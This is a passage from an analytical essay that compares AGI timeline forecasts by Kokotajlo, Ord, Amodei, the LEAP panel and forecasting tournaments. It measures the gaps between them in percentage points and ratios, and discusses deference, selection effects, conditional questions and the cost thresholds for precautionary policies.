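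In their study of the European Central Bank's survey, discussed in the previous section, Rich and Tracy found little relationship between disagreement and uncertainty. Uncertainty depended largely on the individual forecaster, since some people consistently gave wider distributions than others, while disagreement depended more on the state of the economy at the time. They concluded that disagreement was not a reliable substitute for a direct measure of uncertainty.

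The range of experts' median forecasts can leave out most of the variance. For growth in 2030, the middle half of the medians lay between 2% and 3%, which looks like near-consensus, but 84% of the variance was uncertainty within individual forecasts, which that range doesn't include.

People debating AGI more often use disagreement as a reason to be uncertain, as Ord does in arguing for broad timelines. The simplest way to follow his advice would be to adopt the pooled distribution as one's own forecast. On a typical LEAP question, this would widen a typical expert's range by about 40%.

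The pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. Murphy and colleagues point out that averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one. Suppose two people start at 50% and each find an independent clue that moves them to 80%. Their forecasts average 80%, but someone who had both clues should be at 94%, since each clue multiplies the odds by four.

Deferring to other people also changes what the variance split measures. If every LEAP expert adopted the pooled distribution, the disagreement share would fall from 51% to zero, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

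Some forecasters widen their own distributions partly to allow for people who disagree with them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The author says he puts probability after 2045 partly because he suspects he is fundamentally wrong about everything, and partly to leave room for the researchers who regard AI as a normal technology and seem to think such late dates possible. The formula for separating disagreement from shared uncertainty counts all of that tail as his own uncertainty, although some of it is there only because other people disagree with him.

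## Comparing probabilities for fixed dates

Variances and distances depend heavily on the far tail of a forecast, but a probability for a fixed date doesn't. Someone who gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 has made a definite claim whatever they believe about the 22nd century. Forecasters rarely choose the same dates, though, so the analyst still has to estimate the missing probabilities.

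### Three forecasts at three dates

| | Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Ord, March 2026 | LEAP median expert, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Commercial AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, according to most of the panel |
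| By end of 2030 | 50% (stated) | 20% (stated) | 3% (extrapolated) |
| By end of 2035 | 73% (interpolated) | 42% (interpolated) | 12% (extrapolated) |
| By end of 2050 | just under 90% (stated) | 67% (interpolated) | 40% (converted) |

The AI Futures Project puts Kokotajlo's January median at December 2030, so his probability for the end of 2030 is 50%. His curve was at 63% in January 2033 and 76% in January 2037, and linear interpolation between those points gives 73% for the end of 2035. The actual figure is probably about a percentage point higher, because the curve is flattening over that period.

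Ord's 20% is his 1 in 5 chance within five years, which strictly means by March 2031. He also gave 50% by 2038 and 90% within 100 years. The other two figures in his column are interpolated between these points using lognormal segments. Straight lines would give almost the same figure for 2035 but only 56% for 2050, which is surely too low because it would spread his probability evenly from 2038 to the 2120s.

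LEAP's 40% is the panel's conditional forecast converted to an overall one, as explained earlier. LEAP's earliest figure is 20% by 2039, so probabilities for earlier dates rest on a guess about the shape of the curve. The three curves fitted earlier to the panel's figures give 11–13% by 2035 and 2–5% by 2030.

Metaculus forecasters fall between Kokotajlo and Ord, at least for the early dates. In February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which implies roughly 30% by 2030 and somewhat more than half by 2035. Their milestone includes robotics, so they might well give higher probabilities for a purely cognitive one.

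### The years of greatest disagreement

Kokotajlo's probability is 47 percentage points above the LEAP median for 2030, 61 above for 2035 and almost 50 above for 2050. The gap peaks at roughly 62 points in about 2036, when his curve stops rising faster than the panel's. His curve rises by more than 11 points a year in 2029 and 2030, about 6 a year in 2031 and 2032, 3 a year over the following four years and 1 a year after that. The panel's rises by about 2 points a year through most of the 2030s.

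That figure relies on extrapolating LEAP's curve, but a slightly lower minimum can be calculated without doing so. Kokotajlo gave 76% by January 2037. LEAP's panel doesn't reach 20% until 2039, and cumulative probability can't fall over time, so the panel's probability for January 2037 is at most 20%. The gap is therefore at least 56 percentage points however the curves are drawn, and the only remaining approximation is in converting LEAP's answers. The overlap between two forecasts can't exceed 100% minus their gap at any date, so these two share at most 44% of their probability, or about 38% on the fitted curves.

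Ord's forecast is almost exactly midway between Kokotajlo's and the panel's. The gap between Kokotajlo and Ord is widest in early 2033, when Kokotajlo gives 63% and Ord 29%. The gap between Ord and the panel is widest in about 2038, when Ord gives 50% and the panel 17%. Each gap is about a third of the total probability, so Ord's distribution could overlap with either of the others by up to two-thirds. Kokotajlo's and the panel's distributions overlap much less, because the gaps on either side of Ord add up at any given date. For 2035, Kokotajlo is 31 points above Ord and Ord is 30 points above the panel, which puts Kokotajlo 61 points above the panel.

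### How much the milestones could explain

LEAP's milestone requires less skill than Kokotajlo's, but its conditions about cost, commercial release and the panel's agreement could make it arrive later. Suppose the median expert thinks those conditions would take five years to satisfy after AI has matched top experts. They would then give AI the same chance of matching top experts by 2035 as of reaching LEAP's milestone by 2040, about 22%. The gap for 2035 would shrink from 61 points to 51.

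The panel's probabilities would fully match Kokotajlo's only if the experts expected an implausibly long delay between the two milestones. The panel's overall median is about 2057, so matching his probability for 2030 would require a delay of 27 years. Matching his probability for 2035 would require a delay of more than 50 years.

The difference in milestones probably matters more for Ord, because his milestone requires AI to have already doubled the pace of science. If he expects that to happen two years after AI matches top experts, his probability for Kokotajlo's milestone by the end of 2030 would be about 29%, and the 30-point gap would shrink to 21 points. The delay would have to be more than seven years to close the gap.

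Assumptions about politics could also explain a few percentage points of the gap. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for a slowdown. Suppose Kokotajlo's curve excludes a slowdown and LEAP's allows for one. If the median expert sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out AGI by 2035, their 12% forecast would rise to 17% (12 / 0.7) assuming no such slowdown. To reach Kokotajlo's 73%, they would have to consider such a slowdown about 84% likely.

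Accounting for both a five-year lag and a 30% chance of a slowdown would still leave the forecasts more than 40 percentage points apart for 2035, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about AI itself.

### Amodei and "almost certainly"

Dario Amodei's published statements are even harder to reconcile with later forecasts than Kokotajlo's. In January 2025 he said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In February 2025 he forecast that a "country of geniuses" would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

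The first half of Amodei's February statement is consistent with Ord's forecast, since "possibly" is compatible with almost any broad forecast. In the second half, Amodei puts nearly all the probability before 2031, while Ord puts a fifth there. Amodei attached no number to "almost certainly", but the maximum overlap between the two forecasts changes little with the number chosen.

| "Almost certainly" read as | Most he can overlap with Kokotajlo | With Ord | With LEAP |
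|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 30% | 13% |
| 95% | 55% | 25% | 8% |
| 99% | 51% | 21% | 4% |

Amodei's probability of AGI by 2030 is 95%, which is 45 points higher than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo is closer to Ord than to Amodei, so it would be odd to group Kokotajlo and Amodei in a short-timelines camp that excludes Ord.

Ord's argument that people are describing different parts of the same curve doesn't apply to a claim that AGI will almost certainly arrive by 2030, because Ord thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't. Differences between the milestones don't explain the disagreement either, because a datacenter full of geniuses is at least roughly as demanding a milestone as Kokotajlo's and probably close to Ord's.

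The forecasts were made on different dates, which weakens the comparison. Kokotajlo's median in February 2025 was 2028, so he must have put the probability of arrival by 2030 above 50%, and the two forecasts were closer then than the table suggests. Amodei may also have changed his mind since. The passage of time alone would have changed his forecast little. If he had put 10% on arrival before March 2026, ruling out that period would lower his probability of arrival by 2030 from 95% to 94%.

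Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* responds directly to Anthropic's prediction and puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027, as its author defines it, at around 6%. The author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but wishes it had been more precise. If Anthropic meant only that powerful AI by early 2027 was more likely than not, the two forecasts differ by at least 44 percentage points.

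### Points and ratios

By one reasonable measure, the ratio of their probabilities, Kokotajlo and the LEAP panel disagree most about 2030. His probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is about 17 times the panel's, compared with 6 times for 2035.

| By end of | Kokotajlo | LEAP | Gap | Ratio for arrival | Ratio for non-arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 3% | 47 points | 17 | 1.9 |
| 2035 | 73% | 12% | 61 points | 6 | 3.3 |
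| 2050 | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 2.3 | 6 |

The last column compares their probabilities that AGI will *not* have arrived by each date. On this measure, the two forecasts differ most for the latest date, 2050, with the panel at 60% and Kokotajlo at 10%. This comparison is relevant to a young person saving for a pension they might need in a world without AGI.

The gap in percentage points between two forecasts determines how much more something is worth under one than under the other. Suppose a safeguard would be worth $1 billion if AGI arrives by a certain date and nothing otherwise. With a deadline of 2030, it is worth $500 million to someone with Kokotajlo's forecast and $30 million to someone with the panel's, a difference of $470 million. With a deadline of 2035, the difference is $610 million. The ratio of the two probabilities is how many times as much one person would pay for the safeguard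 as the other.

Ratios also measure how strongly the outcome would favour one forecast over another. If AGI arrived by the end of 2030, on a definition both sides accepted, that would favour Kokotajlo's forecast over the panel's by 17 to 1. If it didn't, that would be fairly weak evidence against his forecast, favouring the panel's by only 1.9 to 1. Someone who considered the two forecasts equally credible beforehand would end up 94% confident in Kokotajlo's in the first case and 66% confident in the panel's in the second.

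Ratios are unstable when one probability is small. LEAP's 3% could easily be 2% or 5%, depending on the fitted curve. Moving from 2% to 5% narrows the gap by only three percentage points but reduces the ratio from 25 to 10.

It is also easy to make a change of mind sound larger or smaller by choosing the measure. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author raises the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and calls this almost twice as high. It is also a rise of nearly 15 points, and a fall of about a sixth in the chance that it won't happen. (The author warns that these guesses are not very stable.)

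### The forecasts of 2022

In an older set of forecasts, the gaps are also small for the nearest date and large for later ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Some of them gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar gives the medians in an account written with the institute.

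| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The probabilities of AGI given by the superforecasters and the full group of experts differed by 2 percentage points for 2030, 25 for 2050 and 10 for 2100. Someone who had asked only about 2030 or 2100 would have concluded that the two groups broadly agreed. In relative terms, the gap was largest for 2030 and shrank for later dates. The experts' probability was three times the superforecasters' for 2030, about twice for 2050 and only slightly higher for 2100.

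Groups that agreed about one date could also disagree about another. The domain experts' median probability was three times the full expert group's for 2030, but the two differed by only half a percentage point for 2050. This is weak evidence because there were only five domain experts, so each of their medians is a single person's answer.

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By late January 2023, the Samotsvety forecasters gave a 31% chance that a system would pass a demanding Turing test by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their probabilities were higher than those of the tournament's superforecasters by 30 percentage points for 2030, more than 42 for 2050 and 6 for 2100. The 2030 probabilities differ by a factor of 31, although both groups are known for careful forecasting. ChatGPT was released between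 the two sets of forecasts, and the milestones differ, but neither seems enough to explain a ratio that large.

The tournament does show that wording can change a dated probability by a lot. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked participants about AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13% and the experts' was 25%. Both are lower than the tournament medians for 2050, even though that date is twenty years earlier. More people answered the survey question (78 superforecasters and 59 experts), so part of the drop may come from who chose to answer the earlier question about Bostrom's verdict. The gap between the groups also fell by about half, from 25 points to 12.

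In LEAP's 2026 survey, the order of the two groups is reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply that superforecasters give AGI about a 45% chance by 2050, slightly more than LEAP's experts do. Superforecasters' timelines have probably moved earlier, but the reversal doesn't show that they have adopted the experts' view, because LEAP's expert group is different and much larger than the earlier one and answered a different question.

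### The chance of rapid progress by 2030

Two surveys asked experts for something close to a probability of AGI by 2030, which the LEAP panel was never asked for. One was a survey of economic forecasts by Karger and colleagues. In its rapid scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers, performs as well as a highly competent chief executive and writes award-winning novels, while robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The average economist gave a 14% chance that this scenario would best match the world in 2030.

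LEAP's panelists answered a shortened version of the survey in February and March 2026. The table gives each group's median probability of the rapid scenario, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Group | Karger and colleagues, October 2025 to February 2026 | LEAP, February to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% (7–20%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| AI industry and policy experts | 15% (5–20%) | 23% (12–30%) |
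| All experts | 10% (5–20%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| Superforecasters | 10% (5–15%) | 15% (10–28%) |
| General public | 19% (5–25%) | 20% (15–29%) |

(The 23% here is unrelated to the 23% in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which was a predicted share of panelists' votes.)

The median probability from LEAP's experts was twice that from Karger and colleagues' experts, but the difference was only 10 points, and the middle halves of the two groups' answers overlap a good deal. Economists made up 57% of the experts in one survey and 23% in the other, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the economists' median doubled too. LEAP's answers also came later on average, after several more months of AI progress.

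Disagreement within each survey also looks different in percentage points than in ratios. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the middle half of experts' estimates spans just 15 percentage points, which looks like rough agreement that rapid progress is unlikely, but the expert at the top of that range thinks it is four times as likely as the expert at the bottom does.

LEAP's 20% is harder to reconcile with the 3% for AGI by 2030 in the first table. The rapid scenario seems more demanding than LEAP's AGI in at least one respect, since it includes robots. But respondents were choosing the closest of three descriptions, so the world could fall well short of the rapid scenario and still resemble it more than the moderate one. People offered three options may also give each a fair amount of probability just because it is listed.

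The 3% could also be too low, because it depends on the shape of a curve fitted to later dates, and the panel's answers don't rule out a small chance that AGI comes very soon. The panel gives 20% by 2039, so its probability for 2030 can't exceed 20%. At that limit, it would be 30 points below Kokotajlo's, and the ratio would fall from 17 to 2.5. But this would leave almost no chance of arrival between 2030 and 2039, so a figure of 5% or a little more seems more plausible. The gap for the mid-2030s is much more certain, because the stated 20% for 2039 limits how far the panel's curve can rise before then.

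### How much a two-year shift matters

How much a two-year shift in a forecast's median changes the probability of AGI by a given date depends on how steep the forecast's cumulative curve is. People sometimes argue that debates about medians are a distraction because the probability changes by only a few points, but this is true only if the curve is fairly shallow.

If a forecaster delays their whole forecast by s years, the new probability for date t is the old probability for the date s years earlier. The change is therefore

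F(t) − F(t − s) = s × (average density between t − s and t)

When a forecast shifts, its probability for a fixed date changes by the length of the shift multiplied by the average number of points per year that the forecast was gaining over that stretch. Kokotajlo gave 50% by the end of 2030 and 27% by the end of 2028, so a two-year delay would lower his probability for 2030 by 23 points.

| Change in probability after a two-year delay | Kokotajlo | Ord | LEAP median expert |
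|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2030 | 23 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| By end of 2035 | 7 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| By end of 2050 | 2 points | 2 points | 3 points |

The claim is true of the LEAP panel at every date and of all three forecasts by 2050, but it is false of Kokotajlo's forecast for 2030 and somewhat exaggerated for Ord's. For lognormal forecasts, a two-year shift changes the probability at the median by about 0.8 divided by the product of the median wait in years and the log standard deviation. If two forecasts have the same log standard deviation, the shift therefore has three times the effect on one whose median is 4 years away as on one whose median is 12 years away.

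A change of a few percentage points can still be proportionally large. For example, a two-year delay would lower the panel's estimated probability of AGI by 2030 from about 3% to about 1%.

Kokotajlo has made shifts of nearly this size, such as the year and a half in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. If his whole curve moved earlier by that much, his probability for the end of 2030 rose from 50% to about 60%, and his gap with the LEAP panel for that date widened to 57 points. These figures are rough because the shape of his curve may also have changed.

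The same arithmetic explains why distant medians can shift so much. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of AI reaching parity with humans by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. According to the AI Futures Project, his colleague Lifland later interpreted these as medians of roughly 2070 and 2050, so a ten-point rise in the probability for 2040 corresponded to a median about twenty years earlier. Lifland's own median moved from about 2060 in 2021 to about 2050 in July 2022, while his probability for 2036 rose from a little over 10% to about 20%.

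## Checking whether overlapping forecasts reflect shared beliefs

Two people can give nearly the same probability of AGI for every date and still agree about very little else. One may have borrowed part of the forecast from the other, or both may have answered a survey that mostly reached like-minded people. They may also expect AGI at the same time for such different reasons that the same news would make their forecasts diverge. The overlap figure is equally high in all of these cases, so distinguishing between them requires asking the forecasters more questions.

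### Borrowed opinions

Ord advises people to hold broad timelines because experts disagree. Anyone who follows this advice will base part of their forecast on other people's. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says one could do a lot worse than adopt a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil.

This may be good advice for each forecaster, but it makes overlap harder to interpret. Suppose Anna expects AGI around 2030 and Ben expects it around 2045, and each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. They meet, find no flaw in each other's reasoning and decide to be humble. Each keeps 70% of their own forecast and takes 30% from the other's. If f and g are their original densities, the new ones are 0.7f + 0.3g and 0.3f + 0.7g, and the difference between them is

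(0.7f + 0.3g) − (0.3f + 0.7g) = 0.4(f − g)

All the differences between the two curves shrink to 40% of their former size.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's median | 2030 | 2031 |
| Ben's median | 2045 | 2044 |
| Anna's 80% interval | 2027 to 2033 | 2028 to 2046 |
| Ben's 80% interval | 2042 to 2048 | 2029 to 2047 |
| Overlap | almost 0% | 60% |
| Largest date gap | almost 100 points | 40 points |
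| Wasserstein distance | 15 years | 6 years |
| Disagreement share of the variance | 93% | 15% |

Anna and Ben now have almost the same 80% interval, although neither has changed their reading of the evidence about AI. Their pooled distribution hasn't changed, because they have only exchanged parts of their forecasts. The new forecasts may well be more accurate, since a thoughtful person's opinion is evidence too. But the 60% overlap no longer measures how similarly they understand AI.

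If two forecasters each give the other's forecast a weight of w (up to one half), the differences between their forecasts are multiplied by 1 − 2w. If both instead give that weight to the same third person's forecast, the differences are multiplied by 1 − w, so a 30% weight would raise the overlap from 0% to only 30%.

The calculation can also be run backwards to estimate how much two forecasters would overlap without deferring to each other. The idealized forecasts for Kokotajlo and Ord overlapped by 67%. If each man had given the other's view a weight of 10%, their own readings of the evidence would overlap by 59%. With weights of 20% the overlap would be 45%, and with 30% only 18%. These weights are invented, but they show that moderate deference could account for much of an overlap that looks large.

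Deference also complicates Ord's argument, which relies on both the disagreement among experts and the breadth of their individual forecasts. If some of those forecasts are broad because they already allow for disagreement, as the one in Astral Codex Ten does, Ord is partly counting the same disagreement twice.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few of the people who quote timelines had worked out their own, and that everyone was treating everyone else's views as independent when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This could make people overconfident, because they would mistake a hundred people repeating ten opinions for a hundred independent opinions.

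*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two online forums said whom they deferred to most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra. This suggests that some forecasts in that community shared a source. But anyone could take part, and the survey didn't ask how much weight people gave to each name, so the results can't be used to correct an overlap figure.

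The most direct test is to ask people for their forecast twice, before and after they take other people's views into account. If two people's forecasts overlap by 60% after deference and hardly at all before it, their agreement comes from deference. Clarke recommends a milder version, in which people state whom they are deferring to and how, and ask others how they reached their timelines. One commenter on Forethought's essay came close to giving both forecasts. The commenter gave full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and added that deferring to other experts didn't lengthen these timelines by much.

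People who have followed the debate for years may be unable to answer the first question honestly, because they can't remember what they thought before anyone influenced them. The second answer also has problems if much time passes between the two. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

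Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so a fall from 25% to 20% may not reflect deference. Both groups also thought that whether their peers changed their minds by 2030 would be highly informative. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mainly because trusted peers changing their minds would suggest that surprising new information had emerged, but it couldn't rule out simple social influence. A before-and-after test should therefore include forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers.

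### Surveys of like-minded people

In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopted it. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median answer of 2033, with the middle half of the answers between 2031 and 2036.

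The narrow five-year range describes how much 59 people's medians differ, but each of those people was also unsure. The median answer to an optional question about the 25% date, which 48 people answered, was 2030. A lognormal curve that reaches 25% in four years and 50% in seven has a middle half running from 2030 to 2038 and an 80% interval from 2028 to 2046. By this rough estimate, a typical respondent's own 80% interval is about as long as the full range of all the medians, which ran from 2027 to 2045.

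One commenter on the survey thought it understated the variance in AI timelines, noting that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 80% intervals for superintelligence were 168 and 137 years wide. Another, Buck, replied that each interval describes one person's beliefs, whereas the survey reports many people's medians. The first commenter accepted this and used ESPAI for a fairer comparison, reading the approximate spread of its answers from a chart.

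| | Summit, February 2026 | ESPAI, autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of 50% dates | 2031 to 2036 | about 2045 to after 2120 |
| Middle half of 25% dates | 2028 to 2031 | about 2030 to 2100 |

The middle half of the summit's 50% dates were about 5 to 10 years away, while the middle half of ESPAI's ran from about 22 years away to at least 97. ESPAI's range is therefore at least 15 times as wide in years. The contrast is smaller but still clear on a logarithmic scale, since the top of the range is about twice the bottom for the summit and more than four times the bottom for ESPAI.

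The most likely explanation is who attended. titotal pointed out in the comments that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that people worried about present-day harms from AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't come to a summit on existential security. Another critic guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers agreed that the group leaned towards a particular outlook and considered this fair for an event on existential risk. They denied that the event's reading material influenced the answers as much as the critic implied.

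A simple model gives an idea of how much selection alone could narrow the spread of forecasts. Suppose all experts' median waits for AGI form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 30 years, with the middle half between 15 and 60. If only people with median waits below 20 years care enough to attend, about a third qualify. The middle half of the attendees' medians runs from about 7 years to 15, so the spread falls from 45 years to about 8, and from a factor of four to a factor of two. Actual selection doesn't have such a sharp cut-off, but the model roughly reproduces the contrast between the two surveys without anyone changing their mind.

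Another commenter attributed the gap to wording instead, because ESPAI asks about "all" tasks or occupations and the summit asked about 90% of roles. Wording must explain some of the gap, since ESPAI's answers depend so much on it. But the LEAP panel's milestone leaves out physical work, which several summit respondents said had made their dates later, one by one to three years. LEAP's experts answered only two or three months after the summit and still gave an overall median of about 2057. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, but these seem unlikely to account for a 24-year difference.

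To test for selection effects, an organiser can put the same question to people recruited for reasons other than their views on AI, such as their profession or publications. If this group's medians are much more spread out, the first group agreed largely because of how its members were chosen. Asking everyone for at least two percentiles also lets readers compare the spread between people with each person's own uncertainty.

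The way participants are selected can also exaggerate disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the participants in its 2023 project because they disagreed strongly about AI risk, so the gap between its two groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

### The same dates for different reasons

Even independent forecasts from a well-chosen sample can match by coincidence. For example, Clara and Dev might both give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 but disagree about whether AI will be able to complete month-long research projects by 2030, and about what would follow if it could.

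| | Clara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long research projects by 2030 | 80% | 40% |
| AGI by 2035 if it does | 45% | 85% |
| AGI by 2035 if it doesn't | 20% | 10% |
| AGI by 2035 overall | 40% | 40% |

Clara's overall figure is 40% (80% of 45 plus 20% of 20) and Dev's is also 40% (40% of 85 plus 60% of 10), which makes their date gap for 2035 zero. But if AI passes the research test in 2030, they will be 40 points apart. Clara expects AI to get good at research soon but thinks many other obstacles remain, while Dev thinks research ability is the main obstacle. Asking both for forecasts conditional on the test result reveals this disagreement years before the result is known.

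The 2023 project on AI risk produced a real example. The sceptics' median probability of powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, was 90%. The concerned group's was 88%. Their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future were 2450 and 2045, respectively. (Agreement about 2100 doesn't guarantee agreement about earlier dates, as the 2022 tournament showed.)

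The 405-year gap between those dates may partly reflect different readings of "displaced," since people with the same expectations could answer very differently depending on what they took the word to mean. A reader on the forum where the Forecasting Research Institute posted the results asked whether it would include a future in which people defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests, or gradually turn themselves into artificial intelligences. Still, the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150, so they disagreed about what powerful AI would do even though they gave similar dates for it.

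The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also look closer together in their overall forecasts than in those that assume rapid AI progress.

### What forecasters expected if AI passed a research test

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study that used conditional forecasts to look for the source of disagreement about AI speeding up AI research. The participants were 10 superforecasters and 8 "experts", the study's term for people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress.

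The main question was about "effective compute", which combines the computing power that developers use with improvements in their algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would make AI progress three times as fast by this measure.

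They answered the question first without conditions and then assuming that AI had achieved various results. They were also asked about four extreme events, including the world's energy consumption halving or doubling in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID.

| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
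| Each extreme event | above 18% | below 0.5% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, the gap between the superforecasters and the experts would narrow from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the superforecasters' increase to 18% as a change in "forecasters' estimates", which could lead readers to think the experts' estimate also rose.

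Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans on a set of day-long research tasks, since many already expected this to happen by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some of the superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

The groups disagreed most about what faster progress would lead to. Even when both assumed that progress became three or ten times as fast, their forecasts of extreme events stayed far apart. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions, but the superforecasters started so low that their probabilities hardly changed in percentage points. Part of this gap may exist because the groups understood the condition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while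 the superforecasters were split on whether it did.

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with humans on month-long projects would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration. That seems right if AI succeeds, but probably not if it fails. Each group's forecasts for the two outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome, have to average to its overall forecast. If both groups gave AI a 30% chance of success, the superforecasters' 8% would fall to about 4% after a failure, while the experts' 20% would barely change. The gap would widen from 12 points to about 16.

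The same is true of any two people who give a future result the same probability: they can't expect the result to narrow their disagreement on average, because the gap has to widen after one outcome by enough to offset any narrowing after the other. For failure to leave the pilot's groups as close together as success would, the experts would have to be about 97% sure of success. (This treats each group's medians as one person's answers, which is only approximately valid.)

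Questions that would settle a disagreement are hard to find. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would substantially change participants' views about AI risk. In the 2023 project, one of the best questions was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as replicating themselves and avoiding shutdown. Participants' forecasts implied that the answer would shrink a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 points to 21.5.

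The pilot's small sample limits what we can conclude from it. A median of eight answers is the average of the fourth and fifth, so one person could change it a lot. Even if the eight were a random sample of experts, a 93% confidence interval for the median of all experts would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. They weren't a random sample, and METR warns that they don't represent AI experts in general. It also warns that some medians are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The 12-point gap on acceleration could easily depend on one or two people. The gap on extreme events is harder to dismiss because it is a factor of more than 36 and appears for all four events, although the same 18 people answered every question.

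The forecasts are also more than a year old. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites them as "an 8–20% chance", which makes two groups' medians look like the limits of a single range. It also lists newer evidence. For example, when researchers compared AI's research decisions with those of human researchers, an Anthropic model came out ahead 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked the much larger LEAP panel about AI speeding up AI research, and describes those questions in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

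## Deciding whether the disagreement changes what to do

Kokotajlo's and the LEAP panel's probabilities of AGI by the end of 2035 differ by about 61 percentage points. Whether they should support different policies depends on what each policy costs and how much damage it would prevent.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Take a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L if AGI arrives by a given date, but achieves nothing if AGI comes later. A forecaster who gives arrival by that date a probability of p expects the precaution to save pL on average. It is worth taking if pL is greater than C, or

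p > C / L

The ratio on the right is the action threshold. L counts only the damage the precaution would prevent, so a precaution that would halve a $20 billion loss has an L of $10 billion. Two forecasters who agree about C and L will disagree about the precaution only if the threshold lies between their probabilities.

In this invented example, a government is considering three precautions, each of which would prevent $10 billion of losses if AGI arrives by the end of 2035. The table shows each precaution's expected gain, minus its cost, under each of the three forecasts compared earlier.

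| Precaution | Cost | Threshold | Kokotajlo (73%) | Ord (42%) | LEAP (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | $0.5 billion | 5% | +$6.8 billion | +$3.7 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| Income support for displaced workers | $3 billion | 30% | +$4.3 billion | +$1.2 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| Rebuilding essential computer systems | $6 billion | 60% | +$1.3 billion | −$1.8 billion | −$4.8 billion |

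All three forecasts justify the emergency plan, two justify income support, and only Kokotajlo's justifies the rebuild. The government can therefore approve the emergency plan without deciding whose forecast is right.

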